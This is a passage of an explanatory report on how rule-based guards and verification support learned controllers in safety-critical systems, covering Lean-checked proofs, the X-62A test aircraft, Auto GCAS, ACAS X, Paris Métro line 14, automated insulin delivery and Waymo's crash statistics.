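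*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) adapts the generate-and-check loop to write access rules for software agents and check them without a person. One critic is a conventional program that finds syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply. The other is a language model that judges whether each rule matches the original instruction. Only the first critic can be sound, and it can't detect a consistent rule that misstates the instruction.

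### Proof checking as the favourable case

Mathematics shows what the combination can do when translation is not a problem. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind posted two number theory papers on 2 December 2026. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but in some larger number systems this fails, and the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups. One of the papers proves that in the imaginary quadratic fields, a large family of these number systems, the part of the class group linked to the prime 5 has an average size of exactly 2. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for the prime 3 in 1971.

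Teams of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work with one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), the papers run to 191 and 70 pages, and the agents wrote out the main theorems and their proofs in Lean 4. Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. The agents added no axioms of their own. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a careless or dishonest author could add the hard part of a theorem as an axiom.

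Language models still make false statements at substantial rates, and the agents presumably made many errors while searching for the proof. These errors don't affect the theorem, because the checker rejects any false step and only computing time is wasted. An unreliable generator is therefore acceptable as long as the statement to be proved is exact and the checker is sound.

*Position* cites a system that proved 95.08% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems already stated in formal language. Lean's kernel certified every step it accepted, so the system left the other 5% or so unproved instead of giving false proofs. Amazon's service also uses a sound method of inference, but it approved 14.9% of the correct answers, and about 6% of its approvals were wrong. Most of the difference is probably because Amazon's service has to translate ordinary language at both ends.

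### Which safety-critical decisions resemble a proof

Some safety-critical decisions have an exact specification and a checker that needs little outside information. For most, a program can check only part of the decision and has to accept the rest without checking it.

| Decision | What a program can check exactly | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a drone route around a forbidden zone | Every segment of the route | The map and, in flight, the position reading |
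| Prescribing a drug within a written limit | The dose for the recorded weight, and listed interactions | The weight and the list of the patient's other drugs |
| Keeping a strike away from protected buildings | The distance from the aim point to every listed building | That the list is complete and the weapon hits its aim point |
| Stopping a car for a pedestrian | Whether the car can stop in the space available | That the sensors have found the pedestrian |
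| Attacking a person | Whether the rules permit an attack on someone labelled a combatant | The label |

A generate-and-check loop suits the first two well because there is usually time for several attempts, and a person can take over if none passes. The third is a good use of a rule, even though the rule is incomplete, because a simple comparison of coordinates can block an attack on a listed hospital regardless of the targeting model's confidence.

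In the last row, almost everything depends on the label. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard animals and a fighter may be unarmed, so the correct label depends on what people are doing and why, and it can change within seconds. *Science of Safe AI* notes that monitoring during operation lacks ground truth, meaning the monitor has no correct answer to compare with the system's output. Lean's kernel avoids this problem because the proof contains everything required to check it.

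Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people in a town are fighters, and a classifier labels 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians correctly. It will label about 10 fighters and 10 civilians as combatants, so about half the people with that label are civilians. A solver that enforces "attack only combatants" will approve all 20 attacks, each with a valid proof that the rule permits it. More rules that use the same label can't separate the two groups. That would take new evidence about each person, such as a longer period of observation or a source that does not share the classifier's mistakes.

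## Flight tests and service records in aviation, rail and insulin delivery

Rules work best when they use quantities measured by instruments, such as altitude, a train's position or blood sugar, rather than a classifier's guess about who someone is. Engineers have used rule-based systems to control all three, in some cases for decades. A good record still has to be compared with that of other systems, because it may be due to an easy task or to the engineering around the rules.

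### A guard aboard a modified F-16

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues used it to test their guard, which blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. The backup was a level 180-degree turn, and a human pilot supplied the commands throughout.

The guard was designed to keep the jet between 0.2 and 4 g, between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and outside a geofence, a virtual boundary around forbidden airspace. The researchers told the pilot to break these limits. In one test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick, requesting far more than 4 g. In another, the pilot flew straight at the geofence. The guard turned the jet parallel to it, and the pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll back towards it. In the longest run, which lasted ten minutes, all three kinds of limit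 applied and the pilot repeatedly tried to break them.

The guard completed all 14 test points in five flights. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and outside the forbidden airspace, but exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g. Although the guard capped the command at 4 g, the aircraft's response overshot it. The simplified model used in the proof ruled out such overshoot. A larger margin or a better model would probably keep the g-force within its limit.

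Singletary and colleagues also report that when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and guard. They could have damped this by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but chose not to. The guard also activated earlier than necessary near the floor.

More seriously, the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The model left out changes in airspeed, and the guard had no rule to prevent the loss. The researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) found a similar limit in *Bridging the Gap*, which studies how a neural controller with a barrier-function guard could meet the US military's airworthiness criteria. The guard could replace direct evidence about the network only for hazards that its constraints cover.

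The instruments recorded both what the pilot requested and what the aircraft did, and comparing the two leaves little doubt that the guard changed the outcome. But 14 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of nearly one in five. The floor was also about five kilometres above the desert, so a failure would have done no harm. And a neural network may make mistakes that a test pilot trying to breach the limit would not think of.

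### Learned agents on the same aircraft

Neural networks have flown the X-62A too. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA announced in April 2024 that agents trained by reinforcement learning had made 21 test flights on it, starting in December 2022. In September 2023 they fought mock dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16, though DARPA did not announce who won. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

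The X-62A has other protections besides its safety pilots. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) describe them in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, a safety analysis for a hypothetical formation-flying test. The aircraft confines experiments to part of the F-16's normal flight envelope, which leaves a safety pilot room to recover. If an experiment crosses a boundary, an automatic "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software and restores ordinary F-16 handling. Hobbs and colleagues proposed adding a barrier-function guard inside these boundaries.

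The dogfights show that a learned agent can fly violent manoeuvres near another aircraft when people and automatic trips can take over. Twenty-one flights are too few to establish a low failure rate for the agent with these safeguards, and they provide even less evidence about an agent flying alone. No score was published, so the flights also don't show that the agents fight better than people.

A later project on the same aircraft, Have Remy, tested whether agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations could transfer their skills to a real jet. Aerospace America reports that at least five agents flew the jet on about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025, trying to dodge simulated missiles. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent on a tablet and pressed "go". They took back control when the agent had escaped, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

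The agents mostly behaved as expected, but one banked right and pushed the nose away to turn left, lifting the crew in their seats, and then dived. A fighter pilot would not normally evade a missile that way. The move broke no stated rule and may have been a good one, but it shows why designers of a guard can't assume a network will approach a limit as a pilot would.

The participants judged the transfer from simulation a success. They did not try to measure how often the agents escaped, because some of the missiles were impossible to avoid. The Air Force has since moved on to other F-16s. D'Urso (2026) reports flights of an F-16 with a new autonomy kit, again with people supervising, in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*.

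### Auto GCAS: pulling up before the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a much longer record. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they blacked out under high g-forces, lost track of which way is up or focused only on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, it waits until the last instant when it can still prevent a crash, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

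A rough calculation shows how late that instant is. Suppose an F-16 dives at 200 m/s with its flight path 30 degrees below the horizon, so that it loses 100 metres of height per second. If rolling level takes 1.5 seconds, the jet drops 150 metres before it starts to pull up. A 5 g pull then bends its path upwards at about 39 m/s², since gravity cancels roughly 1 g. The total height lost is

150 + (200² ÷ 39) × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 290 metres

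The system would have to act at about 290 metres above the terrain, plus a margin for errors in the map and the position.

A larger margin would make recovery more certain but would also trigger the system during deliberate low flying. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Unneeded activations can also reduce safety, because a pull-up can be dangerous in close formation and pilots may switch off a system that interrupts them.

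The override is a similar compromise. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reproduces an account by Mark Skoog, who worked on the flight tests of an early version. Pilots insisted on final authority, so the team first let them override the system completely. It then found that an override of 0.3 seconds in the wrong direction could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude.

### What the Auto GCAS record shows

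The Air Force tested the final design in 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. By the rule of three, the failure rate was below about 1.8 per 1,000 pull-ups, with 95% confidence, if the tests resembled real emergencies. That upper limit would fall within the range for SIL 2.

The system entered service in 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) gives the latest count, which comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary. As of 2 December 2026, the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, one of which had two people aboard. AFRL had already credited it with saving ten aircraft after a save in July 2020, so the count has grown slowly since then. There may have been fewer emergencies, or the published total may be out of date.

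Nobody can rerun a flight without the system, so counting a save requires a judgment about what would have happened. Asia Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center's reviews take up to three months. These judgments are more convincing because the system triggers late, so a pilot who was about to recover unaided would have had to start pulling up at almost the same moment.

Two blackouts allow a rough comparison of flights with and without Auto GCAS. In 2016 an Arizona student pilot lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre, and the system rolled the jet upright and began to pull up as the student came round. In April 2018 Stephen Del Bagno, a pilot with the Air Force's Thunderbirds display team, blacked out and died when his F-16 hit the Nevada desert, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Investigation*. The team's jets did not yet have the system, but an Air Force statement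 quoted in the forum thread *Nellis F-16 Thunderbird crash* said they would get it that November. The comparison is inexact because display pilots fly lower and may leave the system too little room.

Auto GCAS has not prevented every crash of an aircraft that carried it. On 6 May 2023, an F-16 had a partial power failure 11 seconds after taking off into thick cloud from Osan Air Base in South Korea. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), the failure disabled the navigation system, the main horizon display and Auto GCAS in under 30 seconds. The backup horizon gave wrong readings. The pilot could not tell which way was up and ejected at 710 feet, and the jet was destroyed.

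This was a common-cause failure, in which one electrical fault both disoriented the pilot and disabled Auto GCAS, which is partly meant to rescue disoriented pilots. A separate power supply and navigation source might have helped, but better pull-up rules would not have.

There appears to be no published count of false activations in service, so the hazards the guard causes can't be compared with the lives it saves. The best available evidence comes from interviews with F-16 pilots. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that they generally trusted the system, kept a healthy scepticism and blamed its faults on hardware. It also found, unexpectedly, that a display cue announcing an imminent pull-up might change how pilots fly, which would resemble an agent's dependence on its shield.

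The system made these saves in large part because the ground doesn't move, surveyors can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. The system does not prevent mid-air collisions, which make up about 24% of F-16 losses. AFRL has flown a combined system that handles both dangers, but in 2021 that system still lacked a suitable data link for sharing positions between aircraft.

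The surrounding engineering also took decades. Early versions from the 1990s had data problems, and engineers reworked the design between 2003 and 2010. Israel is now buying Auto GCAS, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that two more types of jet will get it.

Auto GCAS contains no learned component, but it guards an unreliable controller, the pilot. Its rules don't depend on why the aircraft is diving, so the same guard could in principle protect a jet flown by a neural network. Its service record would only partly apply, because a network might dive towards the ground far more often than pilots do.

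### ACAS X: a table of advisories worked out in advance

Other aircraft are harder to avoid than the ground because they move. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its rules rely heavily on the estimated time to closest approach, which is the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. Two aircraft 8 kilometres apart and closing at 320 m/s have 25 seconds. TCAS orders a manoeuvre when 15 to 35 seconds remain, depending on altitude. Engineers wrote its many other conditions by hand and revised them as they found gaps through experience.

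The FAA sponsored a decision table for ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II. A computer calculates the table from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a penalty for each outcome.

A much smaller version can be solved by hand. Suppose two aircraft will pass each other in two steps and will collide if their vertical separation is then zero. With no advisory, at each step the separation has a 50% chance of staying the same, a 25% chance of growing by 100 feet and a 25% chance of shrinking by 100 feet. Ordering the upper aircraft to climb adds 100 feet to the separation in each case. The penalty is 100 points for a collision and 1 point for each step under an advisory.

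The computer works backwards from the end. With one step left and 100 feet of separation, giving no alert carries a 25% chance of a collision, which is an expected penalty of 25. Ordering a climb removes that chance and carries a penalty of 1. At 200 feet there is no danger yet, so giving no alert carries no penalty.

In the two-step case, staying silent at 200 feet has a 25% chance of leading to the 100-foot situation, for which the computer has already calculated a penalty of 1. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.25, less than the 1 point for an immediate advisory. The full results are below, with expected penalties in brackets. At zero separation, a descent would be just as good as a climb.

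| Vertical separation | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 feet | Climb (26) | Climb (8) |
| 100 feet | Climb (1) | Climb (1.25) |
| 200 feet | No advisory (0) | No advisory (0.25) |

This procedure is called dynamic programming. The real table also takes account of both aircraft's vertical speeds and any advisory already in force. Because sensors in flight leave some uncertainty about the situation, the system averages each advisory's penalties over the likely situations and picks the advisory with the lowest average. The table doesn't change during operation, so it behaves like a set of rules, although people chose only the model and the penalties, not the individual entries.

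MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the method, ran ACAS X and TCAS through the same simulated encounters, modelled on radar recordings. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), by Mykel Kochenderfer, Jessica Holland and James Chryssanthacopoulos, describes the method and reports that it led to fewer near-collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS. Using the same traffic for both systems makes the comparison fair in that respect, but the developers also used simulations to tune the penalties ACAS X assigns to outcomes, and the pilots were simulated too.

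### What verification found in the tables and networks

Averages over simulated encounters can hide rare bad entries in the ACAS X advisory table. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to determine when following each advisory is certain to keep the aircraft apart, then compared the results with the table. They found entries where a pilot who followed the advisory exactly could still end up in a near-collision.

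Not every such entry is a real danger, because the system can issue a new advisory a second later. The proof also assumed that the other aircraft holds a steady course. It still gave the development team, which worked closely with Jeannin and colleagues, specific situations to examine that random simulation might never have produced. Optimised tables, like hand-written rules, can contain errors.

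ACAS Xu, the version for drones, also advises turns to the left or right. Its table took up more than 2 gigabytes, and in 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. The prototype that verifiers studied has 45 networks with 300 neurons each.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of individual networks, for example that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain dangerous situations. They also found a fault in one network. When the other aircraft was far above or below and the last advisory was a weak left turn, the network was supposed to repeat that advisory or report "clear of conflict", but for some inputs it did neither. Their attempt to prove another property ran out of time.

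These proofs cover single advisories, but a collision results from a series of them. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined complete encounters in a 2022 paper whose title calls the early neural prototype "unsafe". They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories and an intruder that flies in a straight line, and still found collisions. A network can therefore satisfy every property proved about it and still fail to prevent collisions, if nobody has proved that it avoids them throughout an encounter.

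The industry standard for the airliner version of ACAS X dates from 2018, and the one for ACAS Xu dates from 2020. The ACAS Xu standard specifies the tables, not the neural networks. Most airliners still carry TCAS, so ACAS X has no service record to compare with that of TCAS. The evidence for ACAS X comes from simulation, verification and a limited number of test flights.

### Paris Métro line 14

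Railways have long used software developed with formal proof. Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Its builder, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers start from a mathematical description of what the software must do and refine it step by step into a program.

At each step the engineers must prove that the more detailed version still obeys the original description. Suppose one rule in the description is that no two trains may occupy the same section of track. An operation that lets a train enter a section must then require the section to be empty. The engineers prove that if the rule held before the operation, it holds afterwards. The next version might store the sections as a list of ones and zeros, and they prove that it allows nothing the first version forbade.

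*Météor* (1999), by Patrick Behm and colleagues, describes about 115,000 lines of B, which produced some 86,000 lines of program code and required 27,800 proofs. The proofs replaced the usual tests of individual software modules. Thierry Lecomte and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the software was still at version 1.0 and that nobody had found a bug in it after the proofs, either in later testing or in nearly nine years of operation.

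That is an impressive result for software of this size, and the proofs are probably much of the reason it had no coding errors. They would not have caught a mistake in the description of the railway, since the proven code would have contained the same mistake. The lack of later corrections suggests that the engineers also described the railway well.

Conditions on Paris line 14 made its record easier to achieve. Trains move along a fixed line in a tunnel closed to other traffic, glass doors separate passengers from the track, and a train can nearly always stop safely. A specially coded processor detects hardware faults that would corrupt a calculation. Nobody can measure what the proofs added, because there is no comparable line with the same equipment and unproved software. Lille has run a driverless metro since 1983, before the B method was in industrial use, which suggests that proof is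 not essential for this task. The Paris record also covers only one stable version of the system. The operator fitted a new control system for the line's extensions in 2024, and its reliability will have to be shown by a separate service record.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but too much can cause seizures, coma or death within hours. Automated systems read a glucose sensor under the skin every few minutes and adjust an insulin pump. Unlike the aircraft and trains, these systems have gone through randomised trials, which provide a proper comparison group.

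Richard Bergenstal and colleagues (2013) tested a rule that stops an insulin pump for up to two hours when glucose falls to a set threshold. They gave 247 people sensors and pumps, and about half of the pumps applied the rule. Over three months, a measure that combines the depth and duration of low glucose at night was 37.5% lower in the group with the rule. Four people had a severe episode of low glucose, all of them in the group without it. Average long-term glucose was about the same in both groups. Since the groups had similar equipment and the rule was the main difference between them, the rule very probably caused the reduction in low glucose.

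Newer systems also raise the dose. Control-IQ, made by Tandem, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the flow of insulin. It stops the flow if it predicts a level below 70 milligrams per decilitre. If it predicts a level above 180, it can give an extra dose, but only 60% of the amount it calculates, up to 6 units and at most once an hour. These limits act as a guard because they apply no matter how wrong the prediction is.

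Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ on 168 people for six months. In the automated group, the share of time spent in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, while it stayed at 59% in a group whose members adjusted their own pumps. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose. The trial compared the whole system with manual control, so its results can't separate the effect of the dosing limits from the effect of the predictions. The 112 people in the automated group used the system for a combined total of only about 56 years, so by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as five severe episodes per 100 years of use.

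A 2022 trial of another device, the iLet, shows how little such trials reveal about rare harm. The iLet starts from the user's body weight and then adapts its doses automatically. It improved average glucose over 13 weeks, but severe low glucose occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years, compared with 10.8 under standard care. With only 219 people on the iLet and 107 under standard care, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

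Boris Kovatchev and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to imitate an existing insulin algorithm. The ACAS Xu networks were also trained to imitate an existing system. The insulin trial tested both the network and the original algorithm on 15 adults, who spent 20 hours on each. Glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, and the network needed a sixth of the computation. The trial was far too short to reveal rare errors like those the ACAS Xu networks had made.

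Published recalls of approved insulin systems mostly concern parts other than the dosing algorithm. In 2020 Medtronic recalled more than 322,000 pumps, including its first automated model, because a broken ring could let the insulin cartridge come loose and deliver the wrong dose. US regulators had received reports of 2,175 injuries and one death. In 2023 Insulet corrected a phone app that ignored a decimal point typed at the start of a number, so someone who entered .5 units could receive 5. A fixed maximum dose would not catch that error, because 5 units is a normal dose for many people. In 2024 a fault in Tandem's phone app drained pump batteries and stopped insulin delivery, with 224 reported injuries.

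Dose limits may also fail to protect users when a glucose sensor is wrong. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its sensors gave false low readings, and reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected with the fault. Many of those affected were probably dosing themselves, but some automated pumps use one of the two sensor models involved. A pump that receives a false low reading cuts the insulin when the user may need more. A maximum dose does not prevent this because the pump is delivering too little insulin.

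## Road safety records of self-driving cars

Insulin pumps and aircraft guards apply short lists of rules to a few measurements, whereas a driverless car has to interpret a whole street, mostly using learned neural networks. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. This is the largest published record of learned systems controlling machines in public places.

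### From separate modules to end-to-end learning

Developers once built self-driving software from many separate modules, with one network to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to read traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that systems built this way became impossible to maintain at scale, and that the company now favours a few large models.

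Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the main model. One part combines camera, lidar and radar readings into a list of objects and a set of learned numbers that describe the scene. A slower part, built with Google's Gemini language model, handles rare situations. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, this part can signal that the car should turn around even though the lane is clear. A final part predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Waymo trains the parts together, so it can use errors in the final path to correct every earlier part. This is called end-to-end training. The full model is too big to run in a car, so smaller models trained to imitate it drive the car.

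Waymo adds a validation layer after the driving network, whereas a pure end-to-end system would act on the network's output directly. The layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and stops any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. It is only partly rule-based. Waymo describes it as a separate AI system that uses reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". Waymo's two accounts do not list the rules, give a proof that the layer enforces them or report how often it intervenes.

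The layer may also miss the same objects as the network it checks. According to the 2025 account, the network's explicit list of objects helps make checking possible. If the network overlooks a row of traffic cones, a checker working from the same list will approve a path through them. Waymo calls the layer independent, but its accounts don't give enough detail to judge how independent it is.

Other developers rely more heavily on a single network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how the British company Wayve trains one model for the whole driving task, arguing that it adapts more easily to new cities. Tesla used to write explicit modules, which its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said were much easier to debug, but it replaced them with an end-to-end network because "codifying human values was really difficult". For instance,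 a driver who meets a deep puddle may have to choose between driving through it and briefly entering the oncoming lane, and it is hard to write a formula for that choice that works on every street.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, objects to relying on a single end-to-end system. He points out in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. All three companies now use end-to-end training, so Waymo disagrees with the others mostly about what should surround the network.

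### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes through June 2026 than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts any crash in which anyone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then adjusts for unreported crashes. A US government study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so 100 recorded crashes represent about 147 actual crashes (100 ÷ 0.68). Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

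Location matters too, because robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts where human drivers also crash more often. Suppose human drivers divide their miles equally between a city centre, with six crashes per million miles, and suburbs, with two. Their average is four. If a robotaxi does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is

0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 crashes per million miles

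Waymo makes this adjustment using small areas on a map.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi company records every crash involving one of its cars, so the rate per driver is the right comparison. Crashes in US police records involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers.

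The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) describes newer work in which Waymo does make this adjustment. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Including them is appropriate for estimating how robotaxis affect injuries on today's roads, but the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such people because nobody records how many miles they drive.

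### How certain are the figures?

The number of crashes varies by chance even if the risk stays the same. When crashes are independent, a count of n typically varies by about √n, so a 95% interval is roughly n ± 2√n. Waymo's rates imply about 183 ± 27 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected from human drivers. The counts and ranges below are calculated similarly and assume that the human benchmark is exact.

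| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance therefore can't explain the difference. The benchmark is a larger source of uncertainty, because removing the correction for unreported crashes would move the injury figure outside its 95% range.

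*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, left the human crash records unadjusted and instead removed minor incidents from the companies' reports. The researchers read 977 reports from several companies, excluded about a quarter and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining incident to the police. Only 22% passed this test, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, with a 95% interval of 68% to 89%. The study still depends on Waymo's mileage figures and the companies' own reports, and Waymo presents IIHS as a research partner.

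The two sets of results agree less closely in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27 for the wider urban area. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo's driving is concentrated in the busiest parts of the city. But Waymo's current rate in San Francisco is still about 64% below the lower IIHS rate, corrected for unreported crashes.

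Empty cars also affect the injury figures, because a robotaxi often has nobody aboard to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 167 crashes of driverless cars from several companies and found that someone was hurt in 14% of crashes involving empty cars and 44% of those involving occupied ones. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that caused injury. But they can't explain most of Waymo's lower crash rate, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%.

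Deaths are much harder to assess. Waymo does not report them separately because it considers its mileage too low. In the IIHS data, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's total distance. Waymo had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal, provided that it obtained all the relevant police reports. Even three fatal crashes would not clearly show an improvement, because drivers who average six over that distance would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The low number of serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely but does not prove it.

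Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. But it combines many software versions, so it is better evidence about Waymo's development process than about the version now on the road.

### Cummings's analysis of crash reports

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems*, uses the same federal reporting system but asks what went wrong in each crash. She sorts self-driving crashes in California in 2023 into four categories:

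| Category | Share of crashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for an object that isn't there, and the driver behind hits it |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | A truck reverses towards the car, which fails to respond defensively |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car runs into a pole, gate or flooded road |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car sees a cyclist but misjudges how the bicycle will move |

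According to Cummings, another vehicle hit the car from behind in 50% of self-driving crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers, a difference she calls a cause for concern. These are shares of crashes, while Waymo and IIHS report crashes per mile. If a fleet avoids most other crashes, rear-end crashes will make up a larger share of its total even if they become less frequent. In the IIHS data, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind in 20% of its crashes, compared with 11% for human drivers. Per mile, however, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than cars driven by humans, although the result falls just short of statistical significance.

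A rear-end crash also doesn't prove that the car braked for a phantom object. Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. Many were presumably waiting at lights or in traffic, though a car that brakes for a phantom object may also have stopped by the time another vehicle hits it. The crash reports can't be fully relied on to show which happened, because the operating companies write them. When Jang had a language model read the reports, it identified the self-driving car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where contact data showed that it was.

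The 2023 figures are also a poor guide to Waymo's fleet today, because Cruise accounted for 38 of the 54 police-reportable driverless crashes that IIHS attributed to Cruise and Waymo that year. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

Her analysis is more persuasive as evidence about testing. She writes that developers had expected missed detections and planning mistakes, but the two largest categories emerged only after the cars went onto public roads. Competing companies also don't share what they learn from crashes, whereas in the 1990s airlines and manufacturers solved many early problems with cockpit automation by sharing accident reports.

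### The role of remote staff

Cummings rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because every company relies on remote staff to interpret difficult scenes or take control. Waymo responds that its remote workers give the car information when it signals for help, and that an outside audit found this use of remote staff consistent with industry practice.

The safety record of self-driving cars reflects a neural network combined with detailed maps, a validation layer, remote staff and a company that chooses where the cars may drive. Remote staff are unlikely to account for most of the avoided collisions. When another driver runs a red light, the car has a second or two to brake, which is too little time for someone in an office to understand the scene and respond. Remote help matters more when a car is stuck and can wait.

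Many robotaxis stopped during the San Francisco power cut in December 2025 because they needed help at the same time. The stoppage hardly affects the injury statistics, because Waymo's analysis includes collisions in which someone drives into a stopped robotaxi, but not blocked junctions or delayed fire engines.

### Construction zones and recalls

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into active construction zones on freeways, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles judged the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

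Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States for the second time that year. Aguilar Prieto (2026) writes in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

Waymo told Fortune that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't affect its injury rate. Its human benchmark also excludes freeways. The incidents could still have been very dangerous, because a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed can kill several people. The regulator had good reason to act before the danger appeared in crash statistics.

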